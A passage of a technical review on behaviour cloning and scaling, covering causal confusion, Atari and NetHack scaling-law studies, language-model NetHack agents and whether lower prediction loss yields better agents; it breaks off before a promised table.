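The results from Yue and colleagues support the claim that, with enough data, larger models depend more on the images and less on their past actions alone. This is narrower than the conclusion on their project page, that scale "provides a practical, robust solution" to causal confusion. The score measures how sensitive a model is to the images but doesn't compare its choices with a human player's, so a model could react strongly to the images and still choose badly.

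The score also doesn't distinguish good visual cues from bad ones. De Haan and colleagues' brake light is part of the image, so a clone that relied on it alone would react strongly to swapped frames. Games contain many similar signs of the player's last action, such as a muzzle flash or a swinging weapon. The score could also rise because a model makes more confident predictions, which can increase the KL divergence even if the model uses the same cues.

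Yue and colleagues describe their best model as competitive with human players in a range of games, but the fault counts cover only the models. In one Quake maze, the player must press three red buttons to open a door. The 1.2-billion-parameter model pressed all three in only about 20% of attempts, but in about 80% when it was given the written instruction "press the red button". Players in the recordings often pressed the buttons while turning round, which made the presses hard to notice. The percentages are rough because each condition had only five attempts, but they suggest that the largest model still missed an important cue.

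Differences between the recorded and live images also caused some of the early models' poor live performance. Only the recorded images had gone through video compression, and the training and playing programs resized images differently. These differences changed the models' predictions substantially. Yue and colleagues reduced the problem by using identical resizing code and adding random distortions to the training images. More recordings with the same compression would probably not have helped. The final training data also included human corrections, under 1% of the total, from moments when a model had got stuck, so the models' play doesn't reflect ordinary demonstrations alone.

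In robotics, Park and Levine list the choice of inputs among the persistent puzzles of cloning, and write that more data doesn't necessarily make it matter less. In two of their simulated tasks, a larger dataset from the same source led to slightly worse performance, and a model four times larger, with 540 million parameters, didn't remove the effect. But they don't explain the effect or attribute it to a misleading cue.

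### When copying solves the training problem exactly

In one kind of robot training, the shortcut is built into the target that the network learns to predict. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps a large robot model unchanged and adds a small network to correct it. When the robot is about to fail, a person takes over. The small network then learns to predict the difference between the person's action and the large model's proposed action, and the robot adds this correction to the large model's later proposals.

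If the small network is shown the proposal it is supposed to correct, it can learn to cancel that proposal completely. Suppose the large model proposes moving 5 centimetres to the right and the person moves 3, so the correct label is −2. For a proposal of 9 centimetres in the same scene, the label would be −6. In both cases the label is 3 minus the proposal. The network can copy the proposal from its input and reverse the sign, but it still has to work out the 3 from the camera images. Adding this correction to the proposal leaves only the network's own estimate of the person's movement.

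Guo and colleagues prove that this holds for any training set. If b is the proposal, h is the person's action and Δ is the network's correction, the training error is Δ − (h − b), which equals (b + Δ) − h. Learning the correction is therefore the same problem as learning the person's whole action from the same inputs. In the situations where the large model failed, the small network has to replace it instead of building on it.

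In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large model succeeded 57.5% of the time by itself. Adding a correction network that saw the model's proposed movement lowered the success rate to 40.0%, although it raised the average overlap between pad and target from 39.3% to 50.9%. When Guo and colleagues gave the network only the size of the proposed movement, the success rate rose to 95.0%.

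No amount of data removes this shortcut, because a shortage of examples doesn't cause it. Data and model size can still affect how much harm it does. A large enough correction network, trained on enough human takeovers, could learn the person's whole action, and cancelling the proposal would then do no harm. Guo and colleagues had a small network and only a few hours of human help, so leaving out the input was far easier.

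Leaving out an input works only if the remaining inputs don't contain the same information. When Lee withheld the drone's last command, the clone began to copy the drone's measured velocity instead. Policies trained with DAgger were the first to fly successfully, but they still copied the last command when Lee tested them on the expert's recordings.

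## What happened when clones of Atari agents were scaled up?

Scaling closed nearly all of the gap on Atari games. Tuyls and colleagues trained clones of many sizes on eight games (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, December 2024). The best clones scored as well as the expert they copied in every game except Space Invaders. Earlier clones by Kanervisto and colleagues, which learned from human players, had closed less than half of the gap on both Q*bert and Space Invaders.

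### The experts and the clones

Four of the games (Battle Zone, Q*bert, Name This Game and Phoenix) come from Atari-5, a set of five games meant to represent the full collection. Tuyls and colleagues had trouble training an expert that did much better than random play on the fifth, Double Dunk, so they replaced it with four randomly chosen games: Bank Heist, Boxing, Breakout and Space Invaders.

The study left Montezuma's Revenge out of the draw because its rewards are extremely sparse. A score that stays at zero until the player does something difficult can't show gradual progress. In the games used, the expert earned a reward on average every 3 steps in Q*bert, every 76 in Phoenix, and every 5 to 20 in the others.

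The procedure for each game was as follows.

1. Train an expert for 50 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. Record about 1 billion samples of the expert's play, each pairing a screen with an action. Set aside about 100 episodes for testing.
3. Build up to 12 networks of the same design, with 1,000 to 5 million parameters. Each takes an 84-by-84-pixel image, passes it through three convolutional layers and a linear layer, and outputs a probability for each of the game's 4 to 18 actions. Only the width of the layers varies.
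4. Train each network to minimise log loss, and save a snapshot whenever its total computation reaches one of a series of budgets between about 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁸ FLOPs.
5. Measure each snapshot's loss on the test episodes and its average score over 100 rollouts.

These are small experiments by current standards. A training run took one or two days on a single graphics card.

### How an isoFLOP curve works

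With a fixed compute budget, one can train a small network on many samples or a large one on few. To find the best balance, Tuyls and colleagues used isoFLOP curves, which compare networks of different sizes trained with the same amount of compute. The method comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022).

1. Fix the compute budget, for example at 10¹⁶ FLOPs.
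2. Take networks of different sizes, each at the point in training where it has used up exactly that budget.
3. Plot their held-out loss against the number of parameters, with logarithmic axes. The points form a U.
4. Fit a parabola to the points. Its minimum gives the best model size for this budget, along with the number of samples and the loss that go with it.
5. Repeat for the other budgets.
6. Fit power laws to the minima, to describe how the best model size, the best number of samples and the lowest loss change with compute.

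The U arises because two kinds of error change in opposite directions. Hoffmann and colleagues write the loss of a model with N parameters and D training samples as:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. At a fixed budget, a larger N reduces the second term but requires a smaller D, which increases the third.

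Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, use an idealised example with E = 1.69, A = B = 400 and α = β = 0.31. For a language model with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, where compute is about 6·N·D, the formula gives:

| Parameters | Training samples | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 billion | 3.33 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | 2.99 |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 3.33 |

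The parabola only approximates the U. Czech and colleagues show that its minimum is in the right place if the U is symmetrical, as in this example, but slightly off if one side is steeper. When the tested sizes are centred on the true minimum, the estimate is off by the same factor at every budget, so the exponents aren't affected. Poorly centred sizes can cause larger errors when researchers extrapolate to much bigger budgets. Such errors are a minor concern for Atari, where most clones reached the expert's level within the tested range.

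### Loss against compute

Tuyls and colleagues fitted the lowest loss at each budget C with:

L = a·C^γ + b

Here γ is negative and b is the floor. The table shows the fits for all eight games. The third column, calculated from γ, shows how much each tenfold increase in compute reduces the part of the loss above the floor.

| Game | γ | Reduction per tenfold compute | Floor b | Best model size grows as | Best number of samples grows as |
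|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | −0.49 | 68% | 0.028 | C^0.60 | C^0.50 |
| Breakout | −0.31 | 51% | 0.005 | C^0.74 | C^0.46 |
| Phoenix | −0.26 | 45% | 0.139 | C^0.79 | C^0.40 |
| Name This Game | −0.25 | 44% | 0.188 | C^0.68 | C^0.50 |
| Boxing | −0.24 | 42% | 0.065 | C^0.77 | C^0.34 |
| Q*bert | −0.20 | 37% | −0.117 | C^0.69 | C^0.49 |
| Battle Zone | −0.17 | 32% | 0.120 | C^0.58 | C^0.51 |
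| Space Invaders | −0.10 | 21% | 0.125 | C^0.79 | C^0.42 |

With more compute, it paid to increase both the model and the number of samples in every game, but the model more. Ten times the compute called for a network about four to six times as large and two to three times as many samples. Hoffmann and colleagues found that language models and their training data should grow at about the same rate. (With C ≈ 6·N·D, the two exponents must add up to 1. They needn't do so here, because that formula doesn't apply to convolutional networks.)

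The floors are much less certain than the downward trend. Q*bert's floor is negative, which is impossible for a log loss. Its formula predicts zero loss at about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, roughly 30 times the largest budget tested, and negative loss beyond that. The formula describes the tested range but can't hold much beyond it.

### Return against compute

A score should rise with compute and then level off, so Tuyls and colleagues fitted the best return at each budget with the inverse of the same expression:

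R = (a·C^γ + b)^(−1) = 1 / (a·C^γ + b)

When γ is negative, a·C^γ approaches zero as C grows, so the return R approaches 1/b but never exceeds it. At small budgets, where a·C^γ is much larger than b, R is close to C^(−γ)/a, an ordinary rising power law.

In Breakout, the fitted formula is R = 1 / (1.53 × 10⁷ · C^(−0.57) + 0.0244), where R is the score and C is compute in FLOPs, so the ceiling is 1/0.0244, or 41 points. The formula gives about 8 points at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, 19 at ten times that compute, 31 at a hundred times and 38 at a thousand times. Each tenfold increase raises the score by a smaller percentage than the one before.

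In an earlier version of the paper, Tuyls and colleagues fitted a plain power law with no ceiling and treated the levelling off at the expert's score as the point where the law stopped applying. Adding the constant b lets a single formula cover both the rise and the plateau, and the data determine where the plateau lies.

Return rose smoothly with compute in all eight games. The next table gives the ceiling 1/b for each game and the compute at which the fitted curve reaches 90% of it. Both are calculated from the published coefficients, and the compute figures are rough because small changes in γ alter them a lot.

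| Game | Fitted ceiling | Compute for 90% of the ceiling, FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 53 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Name This Game | 8,300 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Bank Heist | 585 | 1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Q*bert | 17,100 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Breakout | 41 | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Phoenix | 5,100 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Battle Zone | 84,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Space Invaders | 3,400 | 6 × 10²¹ |

Tuyls and colleagues report that the curves converge "exactly" to the expert's average score in all the Atari games. They plot the experts' scores as lines without listing the numbers, but judging by the coefficients, "exactly" seems too strong for two games. In Battle Zone, clones had already matched the expert at the largest budget in the return analysis, where the formula gives only about 65,000 points. The formula's ceiling of 84,000 is therefore probably higher than the expert's score.

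In Space Invaders, the formula gives about 1,300 points at the largest budget tested, less than half of the ceiling. No clone came near the ceiling, so its height is an extrapolation. If the expert's score is about 3,400, the formula implies that a clone would need over 10,000 times the largest budget tested to get within 10% of it. That would be strange for such a simple game, so the formula may be wrong that far beyond the budgets tested.

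The model size with the highest return also grew at a different rate from the one with the lowest loss. In Breakout the exponent was 0.88 for return and 0.74 for loss, while in Space Invaders it was 0.50 and 0.79. In Phoenix, where rewards are rarest, the best size for return showed no statistically significant trend. Average returns over 100 rollouts are noisier than losses over many thousands of decisions, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

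### How closely return followed loss

Tuyls and colleagues also related return directly to loss. They took the model with the lowest loss at each budget and fitted:

R = 1 / (a·L^δ + b)

Halving the loss multiplies the return by 2^δ when the return is far below its ceiling. The exponent δ ranges from 1.81 in Breakout, which gives a factor of 3.5, to 5.15 in Phoenix, which gives a factor of about 35. In Phoenix, reducing the loss from 0.33 to 0.25 raises the fitted score from about 830 to about 2,560. A modest improvement in prediction can therefore produce a large improvement in play, though the score rises smoothly.

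The second fit has its own ceiling, 1/b (the return at a loss of zero), which is a useful check on the first. The two ceilings are within 10% of each other in Boxing, Breakout, Q*bert and Bank Heist. They differ more in Name This Game (8,300 from compute and 9,800 from loss), Battle Zone (84,000 and 63,000) and Phoenix (5,100 and 7,500). In Space Invaders, the fit to loss has practically no ceiling. So the levelling off is well established in about half of the games, and its exact height is uncertain in the rest.

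Clones could match the expert without a loss near zero. At the largest budget in the return analysis, the fitted loss was about 0.07 in Bank Heist but 0.57 in Battle Zone. A clone would get a loss of 0.57 if it gave the expert's action a probability of 0.57 every time. The Battle Zone expert probably chose at random between several similar actions, which would keep even a perfect clone's loss well above zero. The experts were trained with PPO, which produces policies that output action probabilities, and their training included a small bonus for varied actions.

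The correlation between loss and score comes from models that shared a design, an objective and a data source, and differed mainly in size and training. Other changes that lower the loss may not raise the score. In de Haan and colleagues' Pong experiment, for example, adding a misleading cue lowered the loss but made the score worse.

### The fixed learning rate

The learning rate sets how much each training update changes the network. Tuyls and colleagues kept it at 0.0001 throughout the Atari runs, which let them use snapshots of a single run for all budgets instead of training a new model for each. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend lowering the rate gradually, on a schedule that ends when the budget runs out. In their experiments, snapshots from the middle of a longer schedule had a higher loss than models that finished a schedule matched to the budget.

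*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) used over 900 training runs to measure how much such choices affect the fitted exponents. Matching a falling learning rate to each compute budget lowered the exponent for the best model size only from 0.60 to 0.57. Keeping the learning rate constant during training, but tuning it, the batch size and another optimiser setting for each model size, lowered the exponent to 0.50. This suggests that using the same settings for every model size may have distorted the Atari exponents more than the constant learning rate did.

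However, results for language models may not carry over. In a physics problem, *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) found that a constant learning rate gave significantly worse scaling. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) used a compromise that needs little extra compute. It trained each model once at a constant rate, but branched off a short run with a falling rate before each measurement.

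Tuyls and colleagues acknowledge that their exponents are uncertain but expect the overall trends to hold, which seems right. A better learning-rate schedule would most likely have lowered the losses, so the fixed rate can't explain why the clones did so well. But the exponents aren't reliable enough for planning a different experiment. *Scaling Laws for Pre-Training Agents and World Models* also reports power laws in imitation learning, and finds that their coefficients depend heavily on details such as the tokenizer, which converts the input into discrete units.

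### Which explanations the Atari results test

The results show that compounding error doesn't always leave a lasting gap between clone and expert. The clones acted without corrections from the expert and could drift into situations missing from the recordings, but they still reached the expert's score once their prediction error was low enough. This agrees with the earlier bounds, in which a tiny error rate keeps the gap small even if mistakes compound severely.

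It is harder to tell whether the weaker clones had too few demonstrations or too little training, because training on fewer samples meant both less of the expert's play to learn from and fewer updates to the network. Most of the best models used less than the billion samples available, so a shortage of recordings probably didn't limit them. Tuyls and colleagues leave to future work the question of how a clone would do with a small, fixed set of demonstrations and plenty of compute, which is the usual situation when the expert is a person.

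The study also didn't test whether scale overcomes misleading cues. De Haan and colleagues had drawn the previous action on the screen, whereas Tuyls and colleagues left the screen unchanged. Their clones also had no memory and didn't receive the previous action as an input, so they lacked the easiest way to learn to copy it.

Matching the expert is also less of an achievement when the expert is weak. The fitted ceiling for Q*bert is about 17,000 points, while the best human episodes in Kanervisto and colleagues' data averaged 23,464. Tuyls and colleagues describe their Breakout expert as superhuman. They expect a better expert to raise the ceiling in any game, which is plausible, but they didn't compare clones of a weak and a strong expert in the same game.

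The Atari experiments were run under unusually favourable conditions. Each expert was a convolutional network that chose from a short list of actions, so a large enough clone of similar design could come close to representing it. The expert and the clone saw the same screens, which reveal nearly everything that matters in these games, and researchers could record as much of the expert's play as they wanted. These conditions removed misspecification, missing information and scarce data together, so we can't tell from the clones' success which of them would have mattered most. Data is also plentiful in NetHack, but the expert there is a hand-written program that remembers events from thousands of steps earlier.

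## How much of the gap did scaling close in NetHack?

Clones of the NetHack expert improved a great deal with scale but still score less than half as many points as the expert. Tuyls and colleagues' best clone averages 7,784 points with one type of character, while the expert's recorded games with that character average 17,274. The best earlier clone averaged 4,504, so the new one closed about a quarter of the remaining gap.

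### The game and its expert

NetHack is a single-player dungeon game from 1987, drawn in coloured letters and symbols on a screen of 24 rows and 80 columns. To win, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back to the top and offer it at an altar on another plane, which players call ascending. Death is permanent and every game has a newly generated dungeon, so a clone can't get far by memorising a route.

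The screen leaves out much of what a player needs to know. When a player wants to throw something, for example, the game may list the possible items only as "abh". The player must remember what those letters stand for or look them up in the inventory, the list of things the character carries. ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* points out that many NetHack agents never receive the inventory as input. Some can't tell whether a menu is open, so they may press keys meant for the dungeon and change something in the menu instead.

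The expert, AutoAscend, is a rule-based program that won a NetHack competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. The median score of rule-based programs there was more than four times that of neural networks. AutoAscend switches between strategies such as fighting, exploring and finding food. It is still a weak player by human standards, so even a perfect clone of it would play badly. It averages about 10,000 points over all types of character, compared with about 127,000 for human players, and it rarely gets past the early part of the dungeon.

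In *Dungeons and Data*, Eric Hambro and colleagues published AutoAscend's games and about 1.5 million games played by people. The human games include many wins but not the keys the players pressed, so ordinary cloning can't use them. Clones trained on AutoAscend's games averaged 554 points when the game chose the character at random. The best neural agents in the study scored less than 10% of AutoAscend's average, and Hambro and colleagues concluded that the field needed significant research advances.

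### What strategy labels added

Ulyana Piterbarg, Lerrel Pinto and Rob Fergus looked for the cause of this gap in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023). They modified AutoAscend to also record which strategy was in control at each step, and collected over 3 billion labelled transitions. An ordinary recording contains only the screen and the key. The same screen can lead to different keys depending on the strategy, and a clone without the labels has to work out the strategy from the keys alone.

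The hierarchical clone first predicted a strategy, then chose which key to press with a decoder trained for that strategy. (A decoder is the last part of the network, which turns its internal representation into action probabilities.) The strategy labels were available only in training, so in a rollout the clone had to choose its own strategy.

The hierarchy raised the average score by 40%. Separate decoders also add parameters, so Piterbarg and colleagues tested the ordinary clone with a larger decoder, and it did not match the gain. The benefit therefore came from the labels and the structure built on them rather than from the extra parameters. This is some evidence that AutoAscend is hard to copy partly because of its internal state.

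Piterbarg and colleagues also found that training clones on more games helped, but too slowly for extra recordings to be a realistic way of catching up with AutoAscend. A clone with a transformer, a type of network that can refer directly to earlier steps, averaged 1,318 points over all characters. The researchers concluded that scaling alone was not enough to match the best rule-based programs or the top human players.

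### The first forecast

In the first version of *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in NetHack* (2023), Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues set out to calculate the model size and amount of data a clone would need to reach AutoAscend's 10,000 points, and then to train that clone.

The models were LSTMs, an older type of network that carries a running memory from one step to the next. They had between 10,000 and 500 million parameters, counting only the parts of the network whose size varied, and the compute budgets ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOPs. In the isoFLOP curves, the lowest loss L fell with compute C as C^(−0.24), and the return rose as L^(−2.42). The best model size grew as C^0.57 and the best number of samples as C^0.43.

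The forecast followed these relations backwards:

1. Find the loss at which the fitted return reaches 10,000 points.
2. Find the compute at which the fitted loss falls to that level.
3. Find the best model size and number of samples for that much compute.

This gave 43 million parameters and 144 billion training samples, which takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 37 times the largest compute budget used to fit the curves. A second method, which fitted one surface to all the runs instead of using only the best run at each budget, gave 17 million parameters and 362 billion samples for the same compute.

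The first two relations together imply that return grows as C^0.58, and a direct fit of return to compute gave C^0.55. At the latter rate, ten times the compute multiplies the score by about 3.5. These power laws had no ceiling, so if they continued to hold, enough compute would achieve any score.

Based on early fits, Tuyls and colleagues trained an LSTM with 30 million parameters on 115 billion samples, which took 11 days on eight GPUs. The clone averaged 2,740 points over all characters and 5,218 as a human Monk, which is easier to play than most characters.

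Those scores were far below the target, and the smaller budget explains only part of the shortfall. The run used about 56% of the compute in the final forecast, and at that level the fitted power law predicts roughly 7,200 points, well above either score. The curves therefore overestimated the score when extended to 20 times the largest budget. Tuyls and colleagues had checked their method by predicting the result at each budget from the smaller ones. Those predictions were accurate, but each extrapolated only a short way.

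The first version offers two reasons for the miss. Tuyls and colleagues used the same training settings for every model size, and the compute budgets may have been too small to give the right exponents, in which case the forecast may have called for too small a model. Neither reason concerns what the clone could see or remember.

The same version also forecasts what reinforcement learning from scratch would need to reach the human average of 127,000 points. One method gave 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion steps of play, and the other gave 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion steps. Both amount to around 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, about five million times the largest budget in the reinforcement learning experiments. Tuyls and colleagues did not test this forecast, and the result for cloning leaves little reason to rely on it.

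### Transformers and a lower ceiling

The final version, from December 2024, repeats the NetHack experiments with transformers of 200,000 to 200 million parameters and about 55 billion samples of AutoAscend's play. To bring the clone's information closer to the expert's, Tuyls and colleagues also made new recordings. The clone now receives codes that identify the things on the map and in the inventory, in addition to the characters and colours on the screen.

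The best model size now grew with compute as C^0.61, and the best number of samples as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, the best model therefore had about 4.1 times as many parameters and trained on about 2.5 times as many samples. The LSTM exponents had been similar, and 0.61 is within their margin of error. As in the Atari games, the best model size grew faster than the best number of samples.

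These exponents are for minimizing loss, and maximizing return may require a different balance between model size and data. In the LSTM experiments, the model size with the best return grew as C^0.35, where C is compute, and the number of samples grew as C^0.65. With ten times the compute, the best model would have about 2.2 times the parameters and train on about 4.5 times the samples. The 95% confidence interval for the model-size exponent is 0.18 to 0.52, so the best size is hard to predict for much larger amounts of compute.

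Tuyls and colleagues tested the new forecasts with models of 138, 32 and 45 million parameters, which took up to six and a half days to train. They lowered the learning rate gradually because this had worked better in a comparison than the constant rate used for the scaling curves. The best model scored 7,784 as a human Monk. That score comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

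The score is 49% higher than the LSTM's, although the dataset was less than half the size of the LSTM's 115 billion samples, so more data can't explain the improvement. Tuyls and colleagues changed the type of network, the information it received and the learning-rate schedule, and the results don't show how much each change contributed.

The formula now fitted to return has a ceiling, as in the Atari games. In NetHack, that ceiling is below the score of the expert, AutoAscend. If the formula is right, a larger budget would bring clones of this design closer to the ceiling but never to AutoAscend's score.

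Such a ceiling would be expected if AutoAscend uses information that the clone lacks. For example, AutoAscend might turn left at a junction if it has already searched the room on the right. If that search is too far back to be in the clone's memory, the junction looks the same either way. If AutoAscend turns left in 70% of such cases, the clone can do no better than give "left" a probability of 0.7, which leaves an average log loss of 0.61. If it then samples its action, it will choose a different direction from AutoAscend 42% of the time. Another billion training samples would only make its estimate of the 70% more precise.

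The network's design could also contribute to the ceiling. The experiments enlarged only the transformer and the layers next to it, while the ten-layer convolutional network that processes the map stayed the same size. If that network loses a detail, a larger transformer can't recover it. Unlike the Atari clones, the NetHack clone also receives its previous action as an input, so it may have learned to copy that action, as de Haan and colleagues and Wen and colleagues describe.

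The ceiling is even less certain than in most of the Atari games, because the fit had no data from a NetHack clone at the expert's level. The first forecast's failure is stronger evidence against the plain power law than for the ceiling in the new formula.

### How the claims changed

Tuyls and colleagues became more cautious about what compute could achieve as they revised the paper. In the first version, they asked whether simply scaling up cloning "can close this gap". In an intermediate draft, which added the Atari games, they changed this to "can help close some of this gap". They still treated the remaining difference as a matter of compute in that draft, writing that "more FLOPs will be required" to reach AutoAscend's score.

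Both early versions call scaling "a promising path" to more capable agents. That claim is compatible with the later results, because an agent can keep improving without reaching the expert. But the final version predicts a plateau, which doesn't fit the stronger claim that enough compute would let an agent match AutoAscend's score.

### Testing memory and the inventory

The final version includes two tests of whether missing information limits the clone. In the first, Tuyls and colleagues varied how many earlier steps the transformer could use, and its predictions kept improving up to 4,096 steps. That is far more than the few images most clones in games and robotics receive, but it covers only about a seventh of AutoAscend's median game of 28,181 decisions.

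The result supports the idea that AutoAscend's actions depend on much earlier events, but it doesn't show that a longer history would remove the gap. Some facts, such as the location of a staircase or the identity of a potion, may matter for an entire game, and a network can fail to use a fact even when it is in its history.

In their second test, Tuyls and colleagues examined the effect of showing the clone its character's inventory directly. AutoAscend keeps track of what its character is carrying, and many of its choices depend on it. Earlier clones usually had to infer this from messages, such as the one that appears when the character picks something up. The final design shows the inventory too.

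Both tests measured the loss on recorded games, not the score in rollouts, so we can't use them to work out how many of the missing 9,490 points come from forgetting or from not seeing the inventory. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a higher score when the inputs change, as de Haan and colleagues' Pong clones showed.

The ICLR Blogposts review tested whether better inputs improve an agent's behaviour, using reinforcement learning. In one small task, the agent started with a ring that protected it from either fire or cold and had to choose between fire-based and ice-based enemies. It could learn to choose correctly once it could read its inventory. In the full game, combining this change with several others, including readable menus and information about the character, modestly increased how much of the dungeon the agent explored. Better inputs evidently matter for some decisions, but this result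 gives no reason to expect them to double a clone's score.

### One character or all of them

NetHack scores are easy to misread because some studies use a single character and others average over all of them. The player's role determines the starting equipment and abilities, and some roles are much harder than others. AutoAscend averages about 10,000 points over all roles but 17,274 as a human Monk. The best clone scored 7,784 as a human Monk, which is 45% of the expert's score with the same character. Comparing it with AutoAscend's average over all roles would give a misleading 78%.

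The next table separates the two settings. Most of the scores come from comparisons by Tuyls and colleagues, and the percentages are of AutoAscend's average score in the same setting. The third row shows a language model that Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus trained on AutoAscend's play in a separate project. It received each new screen as text showing only what had changed since the last one.

| Agent | All roles | Share of expert | Human Monk | Share of expert |
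|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone by Hambro and colleagues | 554 | 6% | 1,059 | 6% |
| Transformer clone by Piterbarg and colleagues | 1,318 | 13% | 1,974 | 11% |
| Language-model clone by Piterbarg and colleagues | 1,885 | 19% | 4,504 | 26% |
| LSTM clone by Tuyls and colleagues | 2,740 | 27% | 5,218 | 30% |
| Transformer clone by Tuyls and colleagues | not given | | 7,784 | 45% |
| AutoAscend | about 10,000 | 100% | 17,274 | 100% |

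The ranking by score is the same in both settings, but the language-model clone earned 26% of the expert's score as a Monk and only 19% across all roles. The best clone may therefore be further behind AutoAscend with an average character than 45% suggests. A larger gap would not be surprising, because a clone has less data for each role than for the whole game, and a fragile character leaves less room for mistakes.

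### Which team was right?

Piterbarg and colleagues have so far been right that scaling would not close the gap. Tuyls and colleagues used about 18 times as much data as the original AutoAscend recordings and searched systematically for the best model size, but more than half of the gap remained. Their final fit also predicts that the gap would not close.

But the earlier results made cloning look less promising than it turned out to be. Playing as a Monk, the best clone scores almost four times as much as the transformer clone of Piterbarg and colleagues. Their data-scaling curve covered one kind of clone, trained in one way on at most a few billion transitions, so it couldn't show the combined effect of a better network, better inputs and more training.

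Not all of the fourfold increase can be credited to scale, because comparisons between papers mix scale with other changes. For example, the later transformer did better than the LSTM with fewer recordings. The cleanest evidence for scale comes from within each set of experiments by Tuyls and colleagues, where the score rose smoothly with compute while the design and inputs stayed fixed.

The papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. More compute reliably improves a clone of AutoAscend, and a good design improves it further for the same compute. The remaining gap is probably due in part to AutoAscend's hidden state. The evidence for this is indirect: strategy labels helped more than a larger decoder did, a long history was valuable, and performance was predicted to plateau. A more decisive experiment would train the best transformer on the same 55 billion samples with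 and without strategy labels. If the labels still helped as much at that scale, it would show that more data can't substitute for knowing what the expert was trying to do.

### NetHack agents in 2025 and 2026

No pure clone of AutoAscend seems to have beaten 7,784 points as a Monk since 2024. The highest score by a neural network in the comparison by Tuyls and colleagues is 10,588, which Maciej Wołczyk and colleagues (2024) reached by training a clone further with reinforcement learning. That is 61% of AutoAscend's score with the same character.

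Much of the recent work uses general language models instead, which have read about NetHack but haven't trained on AutoAscend's games. Researchers often judge these agents by their progress as well as their score, because an agent can collect points without getting closer to winning, for example by staying on an easy level and killing the monsters that keep appearing. Expert players can also win with a fairly low score, according to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026). The game benchmark BALROG therefore estimates progress from how often human players went on to win after reaching the same dungeon level or experience level. In early results on BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page, the best language model averaged 1.57% progress.

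Language models have since become much better at NetHack. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game, which Kenny believes is the first recorded win by a language-model agent (*An LLM Beat NetHack*, 2026). It won on its third attempt, playing a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server, in 37,140 game turns. The model had written its own software for playing, including helper programs for tedious tasks, and it kept notes in files so that it didn't have to rely on one very long conversation. It could also consult NetHack's source code.

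That is one win with one of the easier characters, and other language models remain far from winning. In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), six models played ten new games in each of 41 rounds. Between rounds, each model could revise its notes, strategies and programs, but its weights didn't change. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 points in the first three rounds to about 6,000 in the last five. Claude Opus 5's rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from about 570 to 420. The set-up was different, so these scores can't be compared directly with those of the Monk clones.

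Programs without a learned policy have gone further. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (2026), by Ryan, Khan and Wilson of the software-testing company Antithesis, reports a system that finds a way to win nearly 80% of generated games within five minutes. The system searches for a winning path through a particular game, which is a different task from playing an unfamiliar game move by move. Ryan and colleagues describe earlier wins by bots and AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra's, as narrow successes that depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly roles.

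GPT-6 Astra's win shows that a neural network can play NetHack far better than AutoAscend. It doesn't settle whether a clone could match AutoAscend by learning only from recordings of its play, because the winning agent had access to written notes, helper programs and the game's source code, none of which the clones had.

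## Does a lower prediction error make a better agent?

In Atari and NetHack, a clone's score rose smoothly as its held-out loss fell. If this held for every task, researchers could improve a clone without running it, which would save a lot of time on robots and in slow games. In several other tasks, however, clones became better at predicting the expert without getting better at the task, and in one robot experiment the clone that predicted best almost never succeeded.

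### Why researchers measure loss

*Scaling Laws for Pre-Training Agents and World Models* measures only prediction loss. The Microsoft researchers trained transformers on 8.6 years of recorded human play in *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four combat game, and fitted power laws to the models' loss in predicting players' controller inputs. None of these clones played the game, so the results don't show whether a larger clone would win more matches.

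The paper gives two reasons for using loss. The first is that measuring loss takes no extra work, whereas measuring play in a modern game takes many runs. The second is that earlier reports of a weak link between loss and performance came from models trained repeatedly on fixed datasets. Such a model can start to memorise its training data, which raises the held-out loss but may not harm its rollouts. This can't happen if the model sees each example only once. As evidence, the researchers read losses and scores off the graphs of Tuyls and colleagues and found a correlation stronger than −0.94 in every game.

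That correlation alone doesn't show that lowering the loss raises the return, because loss and return both improved steadily with compute, and any two quantities that do so will be strongly correlated. Lowering the loss by means other than adding compute may not raise the return, as in de Haan and colleagues' Pong experiment.

The relation also held for self-driving cars. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) tested driving models in a simulator with other cars, some replayed from recordings and some able to react. The number of failures fell as a power law as training compute grew, much as the loss did. Earlier driving studies found no such link, but they compared different kinds of models, while this one enlarged a single design.

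### More data improved both, larger models mainly the prediction

*WorldToken* tests the relation on a larger scale in robotics. It trained 50 policies on 23 simulated kitchen tasks, using five model sizes and between 50 and 2,900 demonstrations per task. It measured each policy's action error (the typical difference between the clone's commands and the expert's on held-out demonstrations) and its success rate in rollouts. Going from the smallest dataset to the largest roughly halved the action error and raised the success rate by 33 to 39 percentage points, depending on model size. Across all 50 policies, the rank correlation between error and success was −0.98, where −1 would mean that a lower error always went with a higher success rate.

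Enlarging the model had a different effect. The table compares models with 44 million and 219 million parameters, using averages over two training runs.

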